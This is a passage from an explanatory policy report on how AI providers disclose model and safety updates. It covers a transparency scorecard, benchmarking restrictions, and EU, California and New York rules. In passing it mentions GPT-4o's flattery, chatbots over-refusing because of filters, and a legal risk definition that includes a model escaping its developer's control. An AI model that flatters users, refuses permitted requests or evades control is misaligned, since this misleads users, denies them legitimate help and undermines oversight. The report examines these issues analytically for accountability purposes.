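The scorecard covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Its 29 questions cover, for example, whether developers can choose a version that will not change, whether release notes describe changes in behaviour, and how much notice the company gives before it retires a model. Some questions are worth more than one point, so the maximum score is 37, or 35 for Cohere and AI21, which have no comparable chatbot.

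One person scored all the companies. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so another rater might have reached somewhat different totals. Each score comes with a link and a quoted passage, so anyone can check it. Where no company met a criterion, Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples before assigning a zero. They measured only what the public can see, so a low score isn't evidence of misconduct.

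The average score was 16.4, or 44 per cent. OpenAI scored 23, Cohere 22, Anthropic 20 and Google 18. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek scored 15 each, AI21 scored 12 and Meta 8. Cohere's maximum possible score was lower than OpenAI's, so it did slightly better as a percentage. Meta's score is less certain than the others because its API was open only to some developers for part of the study.

The individual answers are more informative than the totals:

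| What the public can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Release notes or a change log | 8 of 9 |
| Safety test results with figures | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Descriptions of how an existing model's behaviour has changed | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Release notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
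| A way to match the model being served to its safety tests | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The fifth row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. In the same sentence, it reports that four companies document such changes and gives the score as three out of nine.

Two of the nine companies flag safety-relevant changes, while most announce new models and prices in some detail. A developer could therefore learn from the release notes that a model has become cheaper but not that it has started refusing more questions.

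DeepSeek's release notes list ten releases in 19 months under the alias deepseek-chat. Developers who read the notes could follow these changes, but a study that names only "deepseek-chat", without a date, might be about any of the ten.

### Matching a safety report to a model

Abraham and Bucknall found no complete "chain of custody" at any of the nine companies. For a chatbot, this chain would link the model that answers a user to the safety tests the provider published. They borrow the term from the handling of evidence, where a record links an exhibit in court to the place where police found it.

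OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 does not specify which snapshot of the model produced its safety scores, although the 40-page document is otherwise thorough. It gives scores for several versions, including gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Someone who repeats the tests and gets worse results therefore can't tell whether they have tested the same model.

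Anthropic came closest to showing that the model it tested is the one it serves. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says that the company ran the tests on the final released snapshot, which has a fixed name in the API, but some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word that the API serves that snapshot with the same classifiers and system prompt as in the tests.

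The same model can also behave differently depending on which company runs it. Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default in a way that OpenAI's own API does not, so a researcher who measures over-refusal through Azure might blame OpenAI's model for refusals caused by Microsoft's filter. The scorecard has four extra questions for seven services that host other companies' models: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

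Two of the hosts already provide some of the information that the others leave out. Together AI is the only host that publishes how much it has compressed each model. Replicate labels each version with a content hash, a short code calculated from the files. Almost any change to the files produces a different code, so a researcher who records the hash can request the same version later.

Abraham and Bucknall conclude that other companies could do the same and have chosen not to. This is convincing for the model's weights but less so for the rest of the system, because a hash of the weights would stay the same if a provider changed a classifier in front of the model. Users also have to trust that the host is running the version it says it is.

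### Terms that restrict testing

Outsiders can test for changes that providers don't disclose, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that might forbid it. Cohere's terms expressly forbid benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly also cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic used such a clause to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and according to press reports, benchmarking was one of its concerns.

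The count of six somewhat overstates the problem, because the scorecard treats a clause that might cover benchmarking the same as an explicit ban. OpenAI was also a direct competitor of Anthropic, unlike academic researchers. Chen and colleagues, Kirgis and colleagues and many others have published tests of OpenAI's models, so the clauses have evidently not stopped independent research, though they may still discourage it, especially at companies that sell AI products.

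### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information, from the energy used in training to protection for whistleblowers. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall doesn't necessarily mean that the companies became much more secretive, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. They also added some companies that scored poorly. But some companies did withdraw information they had previously published. In 2024, for instance, AI21 disclosed how much energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

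Abraham and Bucknall cite the index as showing that disclosure after deployment is one of the industry's weakest areas. This is true as the index defines it, covering how people use a model and how it affects the economy. The index puts changes to the model itself under "release", where companies averaged 69 per cent, one of the highest results for any group of questions. All 13 companies published a change log, but Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not publish a protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which can leave developers unsure which version they are using.

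The index covers only whether a change log exists, while the scorecard also covers what is in it. A company can therefore pass the index's test with a log that lists new models but omits any mention of refusals. The two results are compatible, but the scorecard's is more useful for learning about safety updates.

The index also covered whether companies publish evidence that their safety measures work. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published such evidence, and none of the 13 companies released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

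### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots. According to Wan and colleagues, these duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties due to start a year later. A company can meet them by signing the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote, or by showing that it complies in another way. When the index came out, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed the whole code, and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, DeepSeek and three others had not signed.

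Much of what the rules require companies to disclose goes to regulators, not the public. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing their documentation. A provider could therefore record a safety update properly without users ever hearing of it.

The rules are also vague about which updates count. Abraham and Bucknall report that current frameworks use terms such as "material change", "substantial modification" and "relevant changes", usually without defining how much a system's behaviour has to change. The European Commission suggests a threshold for substantial modifications in its guidelines, based on the computing power used, but this threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning.

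Computing power is a poor measure of how much safety training changes a chatbot. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, ten training examples were enough to make a model much safer. Such training uses almost no computing power compared with building the model, so it would probably fall below any threshold meant for major changes. The threshold is even less suited to classifier changes, because a provider can adjust a classifier's sensitivity without any training, and thousands of users may then get new refusals.

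### California and New York

California's law is more specific about what a company must publish. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The National Law Review lists this among the duties already in effect.

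New York's law uses the same words. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* did not originally require such reports, but the state added the requirement to match California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Neither law defines "substantially modified". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". A company can therefore comply while reporting few of its updates if it sets a high threshold, but it must publish that threshold, so critics can object to it. New York requires more detail about this decision than California does. It also gives a new state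 office the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office might use that power to define the phrase.

#### A retrained model

Retraining changes the model's weights, so it can produce a modified version. Each developer uses its own test to decide whether the modification is substantial. OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant greatly improved its replies to people in distress. That change seems substantial, but a developer that considered only its model's ability to help make weapons might decide it was not.

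The laws also require a developer to publish its report by the time it releases the modified model. OpenAI published its test results for the GPT-5 Instant update 24 days after the release. If the duty had applied to that update, OpenAI would have had to publish a report by the release date, though not necessarily one with those results.

The required report gives the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report if it includes this information. The laws do not require accuracy scores, rates of over-refusal or a comparison with the previous version, so the report need not show whether an update made the chatbot less useful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes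 that gains in safety can reduce accuracy and that there is no framework for managing these trade-offs.

The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes many harms that chatbot safety updates address. The California Legislature limited it to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Neither a suicide nor a school shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge would qualify. If OpenAI retrained ChatGPT to follow its October 2026 rules on violence, it might have to publish a transparency report, but the report's risk assessments would not have to cover whether the rules worked.

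#### A changed classifier

The laws are less clear about classifiers. The more natural reading is that a separate classifier isn't part of the frontier model, so changing it does not produce a modified version. Both laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and they describe weights as numbers "in a frontier model". But they also define an AI model as a "system" that works out from its input what output to produce, which arguably includes the filters around the main model.

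On that reading, Anthropic did not have to publish a transparency report when it loosened Claude Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, though retraining the model to write better poetry could more easily require one. This is odd because the filter is partly meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, one of the few dangers the laws cover.

A change to a classifier might still come under the duty to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how a large developer reduces catastrophic risk, and the developer must follow it. If a developer committed in its framework to blocking certain biology requests, it would have to change the framework before it stopped blocking them. It would then have 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. This would not cover a small adjustment to a filter that the framework described only in general terms, and such adjustments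 probably cause most false positives.

New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These fines give companies a reason to publish the required documents, but much less reason to disclose changes that are too small to report under their own frameworks.

#### Companies that host other developers' models

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's law does not treat a company as a frontier developer if it only hosts or builds on other developers' models. A host could compress an open model or add a filter to it without having to publish a report. Almost all the suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected in 2025 affected open models, so these laws may not cover many of the changes that outsiders can detect.

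### Three proposed triggers

To replace terms such as "material change", Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. Each would require a different response from the provider.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in test scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety questions, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
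| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts have moved further from earlier ones than a set limit allows | Update the documentation |
| Component | Any change to the system prompt, a classifier, routing, search, tools, the computation allowed for an answer, or the way the system splits text into tokens | Log the change publicly by a deadline |

The component trigger would make the biggest difference. It would cover the loosening of Fable 5's biology filter without anyone having to decide whether the change was substantial. It would also cover the instruction about shorter replies that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026. Users could then have checked their complaints against a dated log entry.

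The October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant might set off the capability trigger if the fixed safety questions included conversations with people in distress. A lighter round of retraining might not set off any of the three triggers, because the capability and drift triggers have thresholds and the list of components does not include the model's weights. A provider would therefore have to log a one-word edit to the system prompt but not a small change to the model. Adding the weights to the list would close this gap.

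Abraham and Bucknall do not propose numbers for the thresholds, so it is hard to say how many updates would activate the first two triggers. Whoever sets the numbers must also decide which changes matter. For example, a rule that counts only refusals of dangerous requests would not cover a rise in over-refusal.

They also propose a legal safe harbour for people who test chatbots in good faith for research, auditing or government oversight. Testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set time. The protection is necessary because providers could otherwise forbid anyone to check what they disclose, which would limit the value of a duty to disclose changes.

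Two of these conditions could cause problems. A ban on commercial purposes might exclude companies such as Artificial Analysis, whose tests showed how often Fable 5 handed tasks to its fallback. Requiring testers to notify the provider in advance would let the provider treat their accounts differently. Requiring notice after the test instead would avoid this.

### Objections and replies

#### Disclosure could help attackers

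A detailed account of a classifier could help people get around it. Anthropic made a similar argument for hiding one of Fable 5's safeguards. But a log entry can be brief. A researcher who read "Biology classifier retrained, 7 August" would know why the answers had changed without learning the threshold or the training examples. An attacker might retry old tricks after seeing the entry, but could also detect the change by sending a few requests.

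California and New York allow companies to remove details from their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This seems a reasonable compromise, although the company initially decides what to remove.

Eight of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues studied disclosed how they protect their models' weights from theft. These included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. The researchers think that disclosing this much weakens security little, if at all. That makes it more plausible that companies could safely disclose the date and purpose of a classifier change, though classifiers, unlike weights, face daily attacks from ordinary users.

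#### Frequent fixes would take longer

Safety updates are sometimes urgent. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI quickly changed GPT-4o's system prompt to curb its flattery. If OpenAI had needed to publish a report first, people would have received bad advice for longer.

The component trigger mostly avoids this problem, because the provider would log the change within a set period and not need permission to make it. The capability trigger could cause significant delays. Abraham and Bucknall do not say whether a provider would have to finish the new safety evaluation before releasing the change. An exception for emergencies would help if the evaluation still had to follow soon afterwards, since companies would otherwise have a reason to call every update an emergency.

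Triggers based on test scores could also cause needless work. If a provider runs 20 independent tests after every update, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Regulators could reduce false alarms by requiring a larger change in score or a repeat of any test that raises an alarm, but they would then miss more small changes, including some that users would notice.

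Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to the cost, the extra scrutiny and the loss of flexibility. They reply that makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already have to report changes and retest their products. The comparison shows that such rules can work in technical industries. It is weaker on speed, because a chatbot provider may have good reason to change a filter several times in a week, far more often than a manufacturer redesigns an aircraft.

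#### Providers could game the thresholds

When a measure becomes a target, people tend to improve the measure and not the thing it stands for, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A provider that knew the test questions could keep the chatbot's answers to them stable while its other behavior changed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly and giving trusted outsiders secret questions, though they accept that this would reduce the problem but not remove it.

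A provider could also divide a large change into small ones. Suppose it must report any update that raises refusals by more than three percentage points, and it makes six updates that each raise them by one. A rule that compares each update with the one before never requires a report, even though refusals rise by six points in total. A rule that compares each update with the last reported version requires a report at the fourth update. The second rule is better, but it works only if the provider keeps the older version available for testing or someone saved enough of its answers to the same questions.
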